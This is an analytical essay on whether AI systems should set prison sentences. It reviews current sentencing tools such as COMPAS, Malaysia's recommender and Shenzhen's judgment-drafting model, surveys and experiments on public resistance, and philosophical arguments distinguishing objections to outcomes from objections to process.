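# Should an AI System Set Prison Sentences? Public Resistance and the Right to a Human Decision

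## What setting a prison sentence involves and what AI systems do in it now

At sentencing, a court decides how to punish a person it has found guilty. In most legal systems, a judge makes this decision. Courts in several countries now give the judge a computer program's output before the decision, and lawyers and philosophers have begun to argue over whether a program could make the decision itself. Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, argues that a well-designed algorithm would come closer to the just sentence than human judges do, and that using one is permissible in principle. Isaac Taylor, in *Justice by Algorithm*, is more cautious, arguing that even a program that equalled human judges would need strict limits on how people design and develop it. Many people outside this debate object to a program setting sentences, even when told that its sentences would be as good as a judge's.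 How much weight that objection deserves depends partly on what a judge does at sentencing and how much of that work a program would take over.

### From conviction to sentence

A judge chooses a sentence within a legal range that lawmakers set for each offence, usually with a maximum and sometimes with a minimum. Many legal systems add guidelines that narrow the range for typical cases of each kind. The United States has its Federal Sentencing Guidelines. In New Zealand, the higher courts write guideline judgments for other judges to consult, as *Could AI play a role in the justice system?* (2022) explains.

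The sentence is then adjusted for the facts of the particular case. Aggravating facts, such as planning, great harm or a hateful motive, increase it, while mitigating facts, such as remorse, reduce it. Guidelines can't make these adjustments mechanically, because someone has to decide questions like whether a hard childhood counts as mitigation in this case, or how likely the offender is to reoffend. Taylor points out that even when these questions are answered, guidelines tend to give only an upper and a lower limit. The judge has discretion to choose a sentence between them, but needs principled reasons for the choice, if only so that similar cases receive similar sentences.

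Giving judges more discretion tends to make sentences less consistent. Two judges with the same file may impose different prison terms, and some of that difference is welcome because it comes from fitting the sentence to the person. *Could AI play a role in the justice system?* calls this "desirable inconsistency" and distinguishes it from inconsistency caused by prejudice or hunger.

Choosing the length of a sentence also requires a view of what punishment is for. Writers usually name four aims. Desert means that the offender should be punished in proportion to the wrong, whether or not it reduces crime. Deterrence means discouraging this offender and others from doing the same. Incapacitation means keeping a dangerous person where he cannot harm the public, and rehabilitation means changing him so that he no longer wants to. Some theorists add condemnation, which means publicly expressing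 that what the offender did was wrong, and how wrong.

The aims often agree, but they can conflict. A habitual shoplifter is very likely to steal again but does little harm each time, so incapacitation favours a long sentence and desert a short one. For a man who killed once, in circumstances that will never recur, desert favours the long sentence and incapacitation the short one. Some aims may also not be for the judge to pursue. Taylor suggests that a single sentence may have little effect on what would-be offenders expect, in which case deterrence is a matter for the lawmakers who set the range. Statutes and guidelines can rank the aims, but a judge with a range of several years will still do some of the weighing.

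### Three degrees of delegation

A state can hand over more or less of this work. The smallest step is to give the judge a *risk score*, a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend. In practice the score estimates the chance of rearrest or reconviction, because those events leave a record. Developers typically work out which recorded characteristics, such as age and criminal history, are associated with rearrest, and give each one a weight. For a new defendant, the tool combines the weighted characteristics into a probability and sorts the result into a category such as "high risk". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on these tools, stress that the cut-off between categories is a normative choice. Data can support an estimate of 35 per cent for a given man, but people have to decide whether that counts as high.

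A risk score is relevant to incapacitation and perhaps to rehabilitation, but it does not measure how serious the offence was. A judge who wants the sentence to reflect what the offender deserves must therefore still make most of the decision on other grounds.

A *recommended sentence* goes further by giving the judge a number or a narrow range. A model can learn to produce such numbers from past cases. *Could AI play a role in the justice system?* describes a small experiment in which a New Zealand team trained a model on 302 assault cases, with sentences from zero to 14.5 years, and tested it on 50 other cases. Its predictions were off by just under 12 months on average. The model understandably associated "firearm" and "sexual" with longer sentences, but it also associated "taxi" with longer sentences and "Facebook" with shorter ones. The experiment measured agreement with past judges,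 so a model could score perfectly while repeating every mistake those judges had made.

Risk scores and recommended sentences come from *advisory systems*, which leave the decision to the judge. Thomsen's definition of an *automated sentence* requires that the algorithm's output ordinarily determine the sentence. For example, someone enters the offence and the details about the offender, the program returns "four months imprisonment", and the court carries that out without a judge deciding the case afresh.

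The line between a recommendation and an automated sentence is harder to draw in practice than in theory. Taylor imagines a judge who is free to ignore a program's recommendations but always follows them. The system is officially advisory, but the program determines the content of every sentence the judge imposes.

People would still have a lot to decide even if sentencing were fully automated. Prosecutors choose the charge, and Thomsen notes that they can often charge the same conduct as any of several offences with very different sentences. A court still has to find the defendant guilty. A judge then has to tell the program whether there were mitigating circumstances, because in Thomsen's account the program can take them into account but can't establish that they exist. Thomsen wrote in 2020, and a current language model could read the file and propose a finding, so this limit now depends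 more on what a state would permit than on what is technically possible. Before any of this, lawmakers have set the sentencing range, and designers have decided which features of a case count and by how much. In making those choices, the designers have taken a position on the aims of punishment, whether or not they meant to.

Thomsen takes these remaining choices as a sign that automation would preserve a large amount of human discretion. That is true, but people would exercise it over different decisions. Neither the prosecutor who picks the charge nor the judge who records that the defendant showed remorse chooses the number of months.

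### What courts use now

The best-known risk score is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which courts in a number of US jurisdictions use. It draws on 137 questions, some answered by defendants and the rest from their criminal records. It produces a score on a ten-point scale, and courts use it at sentencing on the theory that a higher score supports a longer sentence, other things equal. Its supplier, Equivant, publishes little about how it works. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a simple additive formula, in which each factor raises or lowers the total by a set amount.

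Most risk tools in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one exception, which helps Pennsylvania's parole board. Critics have long argued that COMPAS, another risk tool, wrongly flags black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. According to the ABA Journal, Wisconsin's Supreme Court still allowed judges to consider its scores when setting sentences, in *State v. Loomis* in 2016.

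Malaysia has gone as far as using AI to recommend sentences. Its judiciary built the AI Sentencing System with a company, Sarawak Information Systems, and a magistrate in Kota Kinabalu first used it in February 2020, in drug cases. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Malaysia* (2026), part of an atlas of AI in criminal proceedings, describes the later version for Peninsular Malaysia. The judge enters the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record and, where relevant, the quantity of drugs. The program compares the case with past ones from the states of Sabah and Sarawak and returns a recommended range. Some of these inputs are odd if a sentence should reflect what the offender deserves, since it is hard to see how being married makes a drug offence better or worse. But a tool that learns from past sentences will reproduce whatever use earlier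 judges made of such facts.

Malaysia calls the output a "non-binding guideline for judges", and judges have departed from it in some reported cases. In *Denis v Public Prosecutor* (2020), the system suggested 10 months for possession of 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The magistrate imposed 12 to deter would-be offenders, and the High Court later reduced the sentence without explaining why. In a 2021 assault case, the system proposed a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit and the court imposed 1,800. Other judges have followed the recommendation. One man who received the recommended 10 months for 0.07 grams argued on appeal that the sentence was excessive. The High Court upheld it in 2025 on the ground that the magistrate had himself applied the proper sentencing principles.

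How often judges follow the tool is less clear. Scroll.in cites a Khazanah Research Institute analysis of rape and drug possession cases in Sabah and Sarawak, which found that judges followed the tool's recommendation a third of the time. The developers had trained the algorithm on only five years of data, from 2014 to 2019. Defence lawyers were uneasy from early on. The Star's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022) describes one with nearly two decades of practice who was taken aback when a court in Sabah sentenced his client with the tool's help.

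A district court in China's Shandong Province introduced sentencing software in 2006, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. The University of Cologne's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) describes Shanghai's "206" system, which assists judges and prosecutors throughout the criminal process, from pretrial detention to sentencing recommendations.

The system that has drawn most attention lately is in Shenzhen. The city's courts launched it on 28 June 2024, and in June 2026 Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026) reported that they had used it in more than 600,000 cases. The article is largely an interview with Liu Zhuang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong who has studied the system since its early days. The system is built on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which the developers adapted with Chinese statutes, judgments and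 legal scholarship. It summarises the facts of a case, identifies the points in dispute and suggests questions for the judge to ask at the hearing. Its main function is to draft the part of the judgment that gives the reasons. Liu says the judge first reaches a preliminary decision, the model then drafts reasons for it, and the judge revises the draft.

The figure of 600,000 covers cases of every kind, so it is not a count of sentences set by AI. The system at first handled only civil and commercial cases, and the courts later extended it to criminal and administrative ones. Yicai gives no separate number for criminal trials. If those trials follow the order Liu describes, the judge decides on a sentence before the model drafts the reasons for it. The Shenzhen system is hard to place on a scale from risk scores to automated sentences, because the judge delegates the explanation rather than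 the decision. China's Supreme People's Court has ruled out automated sentences nationwide. Its 2022 opinion on AI in the courts provides that AI may not decide cases in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes.

No state is known to let an AI system set a prison sentence without a judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi state that in practice AI does not replace human judgment and a human makes the final decision, although their review concentrates on the United States and leaves out research on fully automated adjudication. Buckland, a former British justice secretary, classes "most, if not all" current uses as aids to a judge in *AI, Judges and Judgement*. In *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, Justice Kristina Stern of the New South Wales Court of Appeal finds a strongly held belief in most jurisdictions that AI cannot and should not replace judicial decisions, at least for now. German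 courts reject automated judicial decisions outright, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Germany* (2026). The "robot judges" in news stories are meant for civil cases. Buckland's example, from a 2019 press article, is an Estonian plan for disputes over less than €7,000.

This evidence is good but not conclusive. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice covers selected countries, relies on what official sources expressly mention, and does not claim to be exhaustive. Informal use is even harder to detect. The Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026) found that some AI use by judges in England and Wales takes place outside any pilot or design process, and Liu observes that many judges in China and elsewhere privately use commercial chatbots in their work. If a judge asked a chatbot for a sentence length and adopted it, every official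 record would still show a human decision-maker.

Automation comes closest to deciding prison time after sentencing. In Louisiana, a program called TIGER scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, and a score that is too high automatically removes the chance to apply for early release. bzh.life's *У в'язницях США штучний інтелект прогнозуватиме, наскільки небезпечними можуть бути ув'язнені*, drawing on a ProPublica investigation, describes the case of Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair. TIGER rated him a moderate risk, and he lost the chance of parole despite a clean disciplinary record. A judge had set the length of his sentence, but the score removed one way for him to serve less of it, without anyone deciding that he in particular should stay in prison.

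### The burglary case

In a hypothetical case, a man breaks into a house while the owners are at work and takes jewellery and a laptop. He has an earlier conviction for theft, which counts against him, but he pleads guilty and is plainly sorry, which helps him. The law allows between one and four years in prison. A careful judge reads the file, listens to both lawyers and decides on 26 months. An AI system given the same facts also arrives at 26 months. The dispute is over whether the state should have the judge or the system sentence him, when he will serve the same time in the same prison either way.

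An opponent of the system may doubt that this agreement would last. They may argue that the system would set worse sentences than judges do across thousands of burglars, because its sentences would be wrong, biased or too harsh. This is an *outcome objection*, which better sentences would answer.

A *process objection* is the complaint that AI sentencing is wrong even if every sentence is the one a good judge would give. People who make this objection think that if the system sentences the burglar to 26 months, he or the public has a grievance that neither would have if the judge had given the same sentence.

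A *right to a human decision* is a person's claim against the state to have a human being, not a machine, decide a matter about them. A process objection could give the state a reason to keep its judges without entitling the burglar to demand one. If he has the right, he can insist on a judge, and the state cannot refuse him merely because the AI system is cheaper or most voters would be content with it.

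## What surveys and experiments show about public resistance

In US polls, more people oppose AI in criminal justice than support it, though a large minority supports it. In 2018 the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked Americans about using automated risk scores for people up for parole. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes, reports that 56 per cent found this unacceptable and 42 per cent acceptable. The question concerned only a risk score, and people answered it years before most of them had used a chatbot.

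A newer poll shows no sign that familiarity has made the public more accepting. A majority in the annual survey of the National Center for State Courts, an American court-support body, saw AI in courts as "more harmful than helpful", according to Michigan News Source. But "AI in courts" covers everything from sorting case files to deciding cases, so the survey doesn't measure how many people object to automated sentencing.

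People distinguish between uses of AI. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 Americans, matched to the population by sex, age and political affiliation. The survey covered 100 ways of using or treating AI, including letting it determine criminal sentences. Each participant saw 12 of them, ticked which of five descriptions applied to each (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability), and then rated it from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Across the 100 items, the descriptions participants ticked predicted the average ratings very accurately. People who reject a use of AI therefore seem to object to more than bad results, since a system could reduce accountability or seem unnatural even if it worked perfectly.

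Participants also disagreed with one another a good deal. Differences between the items accounted for only 37 per cent of the variation in ratings. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Arnesen and others in which people viewed AI more favourably in welfare-to-work programmes and refugee settlement than in parole decisions.

### The fairness gap

Experiments can get closer than polls to the reasons people object, because researchers can change one feature of a story and compare the reactions. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments on samples built to represent the US population. In September 2020, 1,710 people each read one story about a 25-year-old, John Smith. In the sentencing version, he robs a bank and waves a gun at the teller, who has a heart attack and dies. He pleads guilty to manslaughter, which carries five to fifteen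 years, and asks for a lighter punishment but gets the maximum. In the other versions, he fails to get bail on a drug charge or a refund for a camera.

Some participants read that a human made the decision, and others read that an algorithm did. The stories presented both as highly competent. Participants rated their agreement that the procedure was fair from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Across the three stories, ratings were 0.466 points lower for the algorithm than for the human. Chen and colleagues call this difference the human-AI fairness gap. In March 2021 they repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story, and found a gap of 0.578 points.

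These differences are modest. Judging by the standard errors in the article, half a point is roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, so the two groups' ratings overlapped heavily. For sentencing alone, the regression results imply an average of about 5.0 for the human judge and 4.4 for the algorithm. Since 4 is the middle of the scale, participants on average rated the procedure as slightly fair when an algorithm sentenced John to fifteen years in prison. The human arbitrator who refused him the camera refund received a lower average rating of 3.6.

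The estimated gap was larger for sentencing (0.56 points) than for the refund (0.35), but chance could easily account for the difference (p = 0.38). Chen and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence that the gap widens as the stakes rise and the decision calls for more moral judgment. The experiment was too small to rule out such a pattern.

### Hearings and explanations

Chen and colleagues also varied the procedure. Some participants read that John had a hearing. If an algorithm was making the decision, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words so the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. Some read that the decision followed a flowchart that would let anyone work out how much each factor had mattered, while others read that the reasoning was too complex to describe in simple terms.

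In the second experiment, a hearing raised the fairness rating by an average of 0.287 points and an interpretable decision raised it by 0.295. Together, these increases almost exactly equal the gap. An algorithm that held a hearing and gave an interpretable decision scored about as well as a human who did neither, and the difference was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting" and suggest that a state could make AI judges more acceptable by offering people more procedure than they get now.

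The result suggests that people see some value in a hearing before a machine. But the comparison favors the algorithm, because hearings and explanations improve the ratings of human judges too. In the second experiment, the human was rated 0.52 points higher when neither held a hearing and 0.65 points higher when both did. In the burglary case, the judge already listens to both lawyers, so a hearing before the system would only match what the burglar gets now. Offsetting looks more promising where human officials now decide on paper, without a hearing.

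People may also value a hearing more when a human conducts it. In the first experiment, a hearing added 0.47 points for a human decision-maker and 0.13 for an algorithm, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08). The second experiment, which was larger, found a smaller difference in the same direction. The successful offset comes only from bail decisions. Chen and colleagues describe it at one point as a result about sentencing, but no one in the second experiment read about a sentencing decision.

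### What lies behind the gap

To find out why people rated the algorithm lower, Chen and colleagues asked participants to estimate how often the decision-maker was right, and to say whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it had understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had a good opportunity to put his arguments. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap in ratings each belief accounted for. In the bail experiment, accuracy accounted for 29.3 per cent, considering all the relevant facts for 27.3 per cent, understanding John's perspective for 12.0 per cent, and the opportunity to put his arguments for only 2.0 per cent.

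Defenders of AI sentencing can take some encouragement from this. If people distrust the algorithm because they think it makes more mistakes, their objection is about outcomes, and evidence of better decisions could answer it. Chen and colleagues suggest that greater accuracy may eventually close the gap or even reverse it, at least where people can check which decisions were right.

That condition matters because a bail decision rests on a prediction that can be checked by whether the released defendant turns up for trial, whereas nothing that happens later shows whether 26 months was the correct sentence for a burglar. People who doubt an algorithm's accuracy in sentencing may doubt that it can judge what an offender deserves, and a good record of predicting behaviour wouldn't resolve that doubt.

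The percentages are also less certain than they look. They depend on the assumption that, after adjusting for people's trust in legal authorities, nothing else influences both their beliefs about the decision-maker and their fairness ratings. Chen and colleagues admit that nobody can verify this. Even if the assumption holds, about 0.42 of the 0.59 points remained after the analysis removed the part explained by beliefs about accuracy. Beliefs about thoroughness explained some of the remainder, but thoroughness is hard to classify. Someone may want a judge to consider every relevant fact because it leads to better sentences, or because they think a defendant is owed that attention whatever the result.

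*Algorithm aversion* is psychologists' term for the wider tendency to accept an algorithm's decision less readily than a human's, even when the algorithm's decision is no worse. *Algorithms in the court*, a study of whether it matters which part of a judge's work is automated, summarises earlier research. Some studies found that people considered algorithms less fair than humans because algorithms lack intuition and subjective judgment, while others found that the difference depended on the kind of decision. In research on courts, people tended to trust human judges more, or at least to distrust a fully automated process.

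People may be more averse to algorithms in sentencing than in most other tasks. Leiden Law Blog's *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine?* argues that this aversion is stronger when symbolic values and beliefs are at stake. Psychologists quoted in University of Kent's *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions* warn that people may resist leaving high-stakes moral decisions to AI because they think it lacks human experience and genuine understanding.

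*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 300 people found AI more acceptable when it checked whether others had complied with moral rules than when it made moral decisions itself. Participants who already liked AI rated it higher in general, but the difference remained after controlling for this. Some participants said in their own words that AI has no ulterior motives, a point they made more often about checking compliance than about making moral decisions. Others thought moral decisions need a human because such decisions are emotional, subjective and complex.

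At sentencing, a judge checks that the sentence falls within the guidelines, which is close to checking compliance, and also decides how much a defendant's hard childhood should count, which is a moral decision. Someone could therefore welcome a program that flags inconsistent sentences and still oppose letting it choose the sentence.

### Where resistance weakens or disappears

Lay people who set a sentence themselves seem as willing to follow an AI's advice as a judge's. In Japan, lay judges sit with professional judges and help decide both the verdict and the sentence. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two experiments in which members of the Japanese public were asked to imagine themselves in a similar role. In the first, 1,735 people read about a woman who strangled her husband in his sleep. In one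 version he had regularly abused her, and in the other she was fed up with his chronic illness.

Everyone then read two recommendations, one from a very experienced judge and one from an AI that had learned from a great deal of case law. For half the participants, the judge recommended prison and the AI a suspended sentence, and for the other half the recommendations were swapped. Participants marked their own decision on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). The second experiment, with 1,731 people, used the case of a man who killed his mother, either because she had terminal cancer and wanted to die or because he resented pressure to leave the house.

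In two experiments, Watamura and colleagues found that it made no detectable difference who had recommended prison, whether or not there were mitigating circumstances. They had expected people to side with the judge when the case called for sympathy. The mitigating circumstances themselves had a large effect, lowering the average from 5.20 to 3.43 in the first experiment and from 5.98 to 3.64 in the second.

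About half the participants in each experiment failed a check on whether they had read the story properly, which left 787 and 860 people for the analysis. Those groups were still large enough to give a good chance of detecting a small effect. A more serious problem is that the experiments had no group that saw the case without recommendations, so the results cannot distinguish people who ignored both recommendations and went by the facts from people who gave the two equal weight.

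Participants also kept the decision for themselves. These results don't contradict Chen and colleagues, whose participants read about an algorithm that made the decision, because someone can be as open to advice from an AI as from a judge and still refuse to let the AI decide. Watamura and colleagues also suggest that they may have found no aversion because people value objectivity highly in criminal trials or have become used to AI through tools like ChatGPT. Earlier studies may also overstate aversion if researchers who find none are less likely to publish.

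Earlier studies had mixed results. In one, 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters. In an experiment by Yalcin and others about a divorce, people trusted a human judge more than an automated one and were more willing to take their case to the human. Watamura and others showed people clips of a trial and found that they trusted a robot judge as much as a human judge, and accepted its sentence to the same extent, when the robot showed empathy towards the defendant.

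People may also object to how a punishment is decided without objecting to the punishment itself. Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2024), in *Perceptions of Justice*, compared identical punishments from a judge or an AI program. Their 209 participants were fellow students, friends and relatives of students on an environmental economics course. Each read about someone who got either two hours of community service for refusing to pick up a dog's waste or a year in prison for setting fire to dry grass and burning ten hectares of forest.

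On a seven-point scale, participants rated how much the punishment would discourage others. The average was 4.46 for the AI and 4.14 for the judge, but when the cases were analyzed separately, only the dog-waste case showed a significant difference. Participants also rated how fair the punishment was, and Grolleau and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI (5.01) and the judge (5.16).

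A sample of this size could easily miss a gap as small as the one Chen and colleagues found. The two teams also asked different questions, Chen and colleagues about the fairness of the procedure and Grolleau and colleagues about the fairness of the punishment. A person might well think a year in prison is fair for burning down a forest and still object to a program imposing it.

Some groups resist less than others. Biały and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Kim and Peng examined the perceived risk, permissibility and social approval of AI in judicial decisions, and found higher approval among racial and ethnic minorities. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, gave 1,800 black, Hispanic and white Americans stories about a judge who made a bail or sentencing decision either with advice from AI or on expertise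 alone. Participants generally considered the judge who relied on expertise more legitimate. But black participants trusted the AI-assisted decisions more, and considered them fairer, than white and Hispanic participants did. Hispanic participants did not share this view, so the difference isn't simply between minorities and the majority.

One plausible explanation is that people compare the machine with the judges they expect to face. Fine and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 84 per cent of black adults said that the courts and police treat them less fairly than white people. Someone who expects a biased judge has less to lose by being sentenced by a program, even if the program may be biased too. If so, part of the disagreement over AI sentencing is about how good human judges are. We also can't assume that the people most likely to be sentenced share the average view of the public.

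### What the designs leave open

Participants in these experiments read about somebody else's case, and nobody's liberty depended on their answers. A defendant might care more about the length of his sentence than about who set it, or he might care far more than a survey respondent about having a human being in front of him. Ratings of John Smith's case do little to show which is more likely.

People also had no experience of automated sentencing, so they had to imagine it. Chen and colleagues collected their data in 2020 and 2021, when few Americans had talked with a computer that could answer sensibly. Attitudes may soften as people get used to such systems, or harden after a well-publicised mistake.

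People who object to AI sentences even when told that they would be as good as a judge's may not believe what they were told. Chen and colleagues' bail story described the judge and the algorithm in the same words, as able to predict risk "to a very high degree of accuracy". Participants still thought the algorithm less accurate, and the mediation analysis suggests that they rated it lower partly for that reason. Someone who objects despite the assurance may therefore have an ordinary outcome objection. To isolate a process objection, researchers would have to find people who accept that the system sentences as well as a judge and ask whether they still object.

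Even a clear answer to that question would not settle whether such people are right, since a common intuition may not be evidence of a moral truth. People can also be too easily satisfied. Chen and colleagues warn that a state could win approval with long hearings that change nothing, or with soothing explanations that are false. Public resistance still matters in practice. Research in legal psychology suggests that people obey the law partly because they consider its procedures fair, so using AI judges to save money could reduce compliance with the law.

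The evidence supports the claim that many, but not all, people object to AI sentencing. In 2018, 42 per cent of Americans accepted parole risk scores, and the average rating of an algorithm's sentencing procedure fell on the fair side of the scale. Objections also vary with how the system is used. People judge it less harshly when the defendant has a hearing and can follow the decision, and lay people who make the final decision themselves show no preference for a judge's advice over an AI's. A poll that asked only about "AI judges", with none of these details, would measure reactions to whatever procedure each respondent imagined.

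## How to separate an objection to outcomes from an objection to process

People who object to an AI system sentencing the burglar may not know whether they object to outcomes or to process. One way to find out is to ask them to suppose that a judge and the AI would both give 26 months. If they still object to the AI, their objection is to process; otherwise, it is to outcomes.

Supporters and opponents of AI judges both test objections by supposing that an AI's decisions match a human judge's. The law professor Eugene Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposes a contest in which a program and, say, ten average human performers do the same tasks, and a panel of experts marks the results without knowing whose they are. He argues that a state should in principle accept a program that matches the average judge, because the output matters and not the method. Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024),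 in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, also supposes that nobody can tell the AI's decisions from a judge's, but concludes that they would still be defective. Unlike complaints about errors or bias, his objection would still apply as the technology improved.

Whether two outputs count as the same depends on who observes them. Blass, in *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, gives the example of washing dishes by hand or in a dishwasher. A child who later takes a clean glass from the cupboard can't tell which method was used, but the parent who did the washing can. Similarly, the prison needs to know only the number of months, while the burglar also experiences a hearing and reads the reasons. Volokh counts written reasons as part of the output because he thinks an AI judge that only announced results would lack credibility.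 A fair comparison should therefore give the burglar the same hearing and written reasons in both versions. Otherwise he may be objecting to a missing explanation, which a better system could supply.

### Diagnosis and sentencing

John Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, compares sentencing with cancer diagnosis. A patient wants the most accurate diagnosis available and may not care whether a doctor or a program makes it. But a defendant sentenced by a robot judge seems to lose something important, even if the robot is less biased than a human judge and more consistent in similar cases. Tasioulas suggests that one thing the defendant loses is a kind of reciprocity between fellow citizens.

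Tasioulas contrasts a robot judge with a machine that diagnoses cancer to argue that the process sometimes matters in its own right, and not only because a good process tends to give good results. A life may depend on the diagnosis, so if people object only to the robot judge, neither the high stakes nor a general dislike of machines explains why. Volokh sees no such difference between the two tasks. In his view, a program that writes good enough judicial opinions should judge, just as one that diagnoses reliably enough should diagnose.

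Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, gives another example. A person choosing a life partner has reason to make their own choice, even if they reasonably believe that a parent or a government data analyst would choose better. This shows that process can matter, but the burglar doesn't get to choose his own sentence under either system, so he must be losing something else. Tasioulas also accepts that gains in consistency or efficiency could outweigh the loss, and thinks each proposal has to be weighed separately.

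The contrast between medicine and sentencing is also less clear than it first seems, because more than accuracy can matter in medicine too. Tasioulas opens the same chapter with a passage in which Plato describes two doctors. One treats slaves by trial and error and explains nothing to them, while the other listens to his free patients and prescribes nothing without their consent. Plato's speakers prefer the second. The sharper contrast is between establishing a fact and deciding what to do to someone. Whether a tumour is malignant doesn't depend on how anyone finds out, but choosing a treatment is a little more like choosing a sentence.

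A case may have no single right prison sentence. Tasioulas thinks several can be equally defensible when the values at stake conflict, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that in many cases a decision is right partly because a defensible process produced it. If Ebrahimi Afrouzi is right, stipulating that the machine's sentence is "just as good" assumes part of what is in dispute. It is safer to stipulate only that the two sentences are the same length.

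### Five ways to reach 26 months

The burglary case allows finer comparisons. In each version below, the same man gets 26 months for the same burglary. In the first four, a human judge pronounces the sentence, and the versions differ only in how its length was decided.

| How the court reaches 26 months | Who sentences him | Do his own circumstances affect the number? | Why 26 and not 30? |
|---|---|---|---|
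| Deliberation | A judge | Yes | The judge's reasons |
| A sentencing grid | A judge | Only those the grid lists | The grid's rule |
| A term fixed by statute | A judge | No | Lawmakers chose 26 |
| A lottery within the legal range | A judge | No | Chance |
| An AI system | No person | Yes | Disputed |

A grid is a table that converts the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record into a number. Comparing a judge who applies the grid with one who deliberates isolates the effect of discretion. If the burglar objects to the AI system because nobody was free to depart from the rules for his sake, he has the same objection to the grid. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein make the case for algorithms in their book *Noise*. Tasioulas criticises them for assuming that worries about dignity concern only the freedom to depart from rules. He thinks it also matters who follows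 the rules. A judge who applies the grid has committed himself to applying the law and can answer for applying it to this man.

If a judge sets a burglar's sentence by lottery and draws 26 months, the burglar seems to have a good complaint even if a careful judge would have chosen the same number, because nothing about him or his crime explains why he got 26 months and not 40. This is the clearest evidence that someone can object to the process even when the sentence is correct, and it doesn't involve a machine. The AI system differs from the lottery because it would have given a different number to a burglar with a worse record, while the lottery is right only by luck. The complaint also seems to weaken as the range of possible numbers narrows. If the reasons support anything from 25 to 27 months and nothing more precise, drawing one of the three numbers seems little worse than having a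 judge pick one.

Fixed sentences are a hard case for the objection to process. If lawmakers set a sentence of 26 months for every house burglar, the judge can't consider a burglar's guilty plea or remorse, although an AI system could. Anyone who opposes AI sentencing because no human weighs the individual case must therefore object to the statute too.

Many people object to fixed terms, but often because the terms are too harsh for unusual offenders, which is an objection to the outcome. This burglar would have received 26 months anyway. If he still has a complaint, it is that nobody considered whether he deserved less, and he could make the same complaint about a fixed term imposed without a computer.

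An opponent who accepts the statute but rejects the AI system needs another difference between them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that even a judge who applies a rule mechanically can give the rule as a reason, and a rule is at least the kind of thing that could justify a sentence. An AI system that has learned from past cases arrives at 26 because of statistical patterns in them, and he argues that a pattern doesn't establish what ought to happen to the burglar.

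But lawmakers could turn the system's output into a rule. Blass describes a proposal by another legal scholar, Livermore, for laws under which something counts as a vehicle if and only if an algorithm classifies it as one. A burglary statute could likewise set the sentence at whatever the system returns. The judge could then say that the law requires 26 months, just as under the fixed term. People would find it harder to know the sentence in advance, but they might be able to ask the system. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a state whose "Judge.AI" gives advisory opinions before people act as well as decisions afterwards.

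The remaining difference is that lawmakers who write "26 months" into a statute know what they are imposing on burglars and can defend it, while lawmakers who adopt the system may not know what sentences it will produce. This difference matters for how far the lawmakers answer for the sentence, but it doesn't show that a person must decide each case.

The most revealing comparison may be between a judge who reads out a fixed prison term and a machine that prints it, since neither weighs anything. Tasioulas's argument implies that a burglar still loses something when the machine replaces this judge, because nobody takes responsibility for applying the law to him. The loss seems smaller than when a machine replaces a judge who weighs the case, which suggests that much of the resistance to AI sentencing, though perhaps not all, concerns judgement.

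The AI system differs from the deliberating judge both in being a machine and in relying on learned patterns instead of reasons. We can separate these differences by considering a program that applies the grid using rules its designers wrote in plain language. Tasioulas allows that such a program might deal with much of the problem of explanation, but he would still object that it cannot answer for its decisions. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument applies only to systems that work from correlations, so it does not cover this program.

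Replacing judges with an AI system would have side effects. Blass notes that the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which American lawmakers passed to reduce disparities between judges, unexpectedly led most defendants to take plea deals instead of going to trial. Tasioulas worries that people would lose the skill of judging, and with it the ability to check the machines. These are serious objections to the results of the change, but they don't show that anything is wrong with the process itself.

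### Whether to trust the reaction

People may object in these cases only because they don't believe the stipulation that the system sentences as well as a judge, as seems to have happened with some of Chen and colleagues' participants. Such doubts are reasonable, since it is unclear how anyone would establish this. Volokh would ask whether experts find the system's opinions persuasive. For legal decisions more generally, *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* proposes testing whether robot judges match the decisions of human appeal judges better than lower-level judges do. Like the New Zealand experiment with assault cases, both tests measure agreement with human experts, not whether an offender deserves the sentence.

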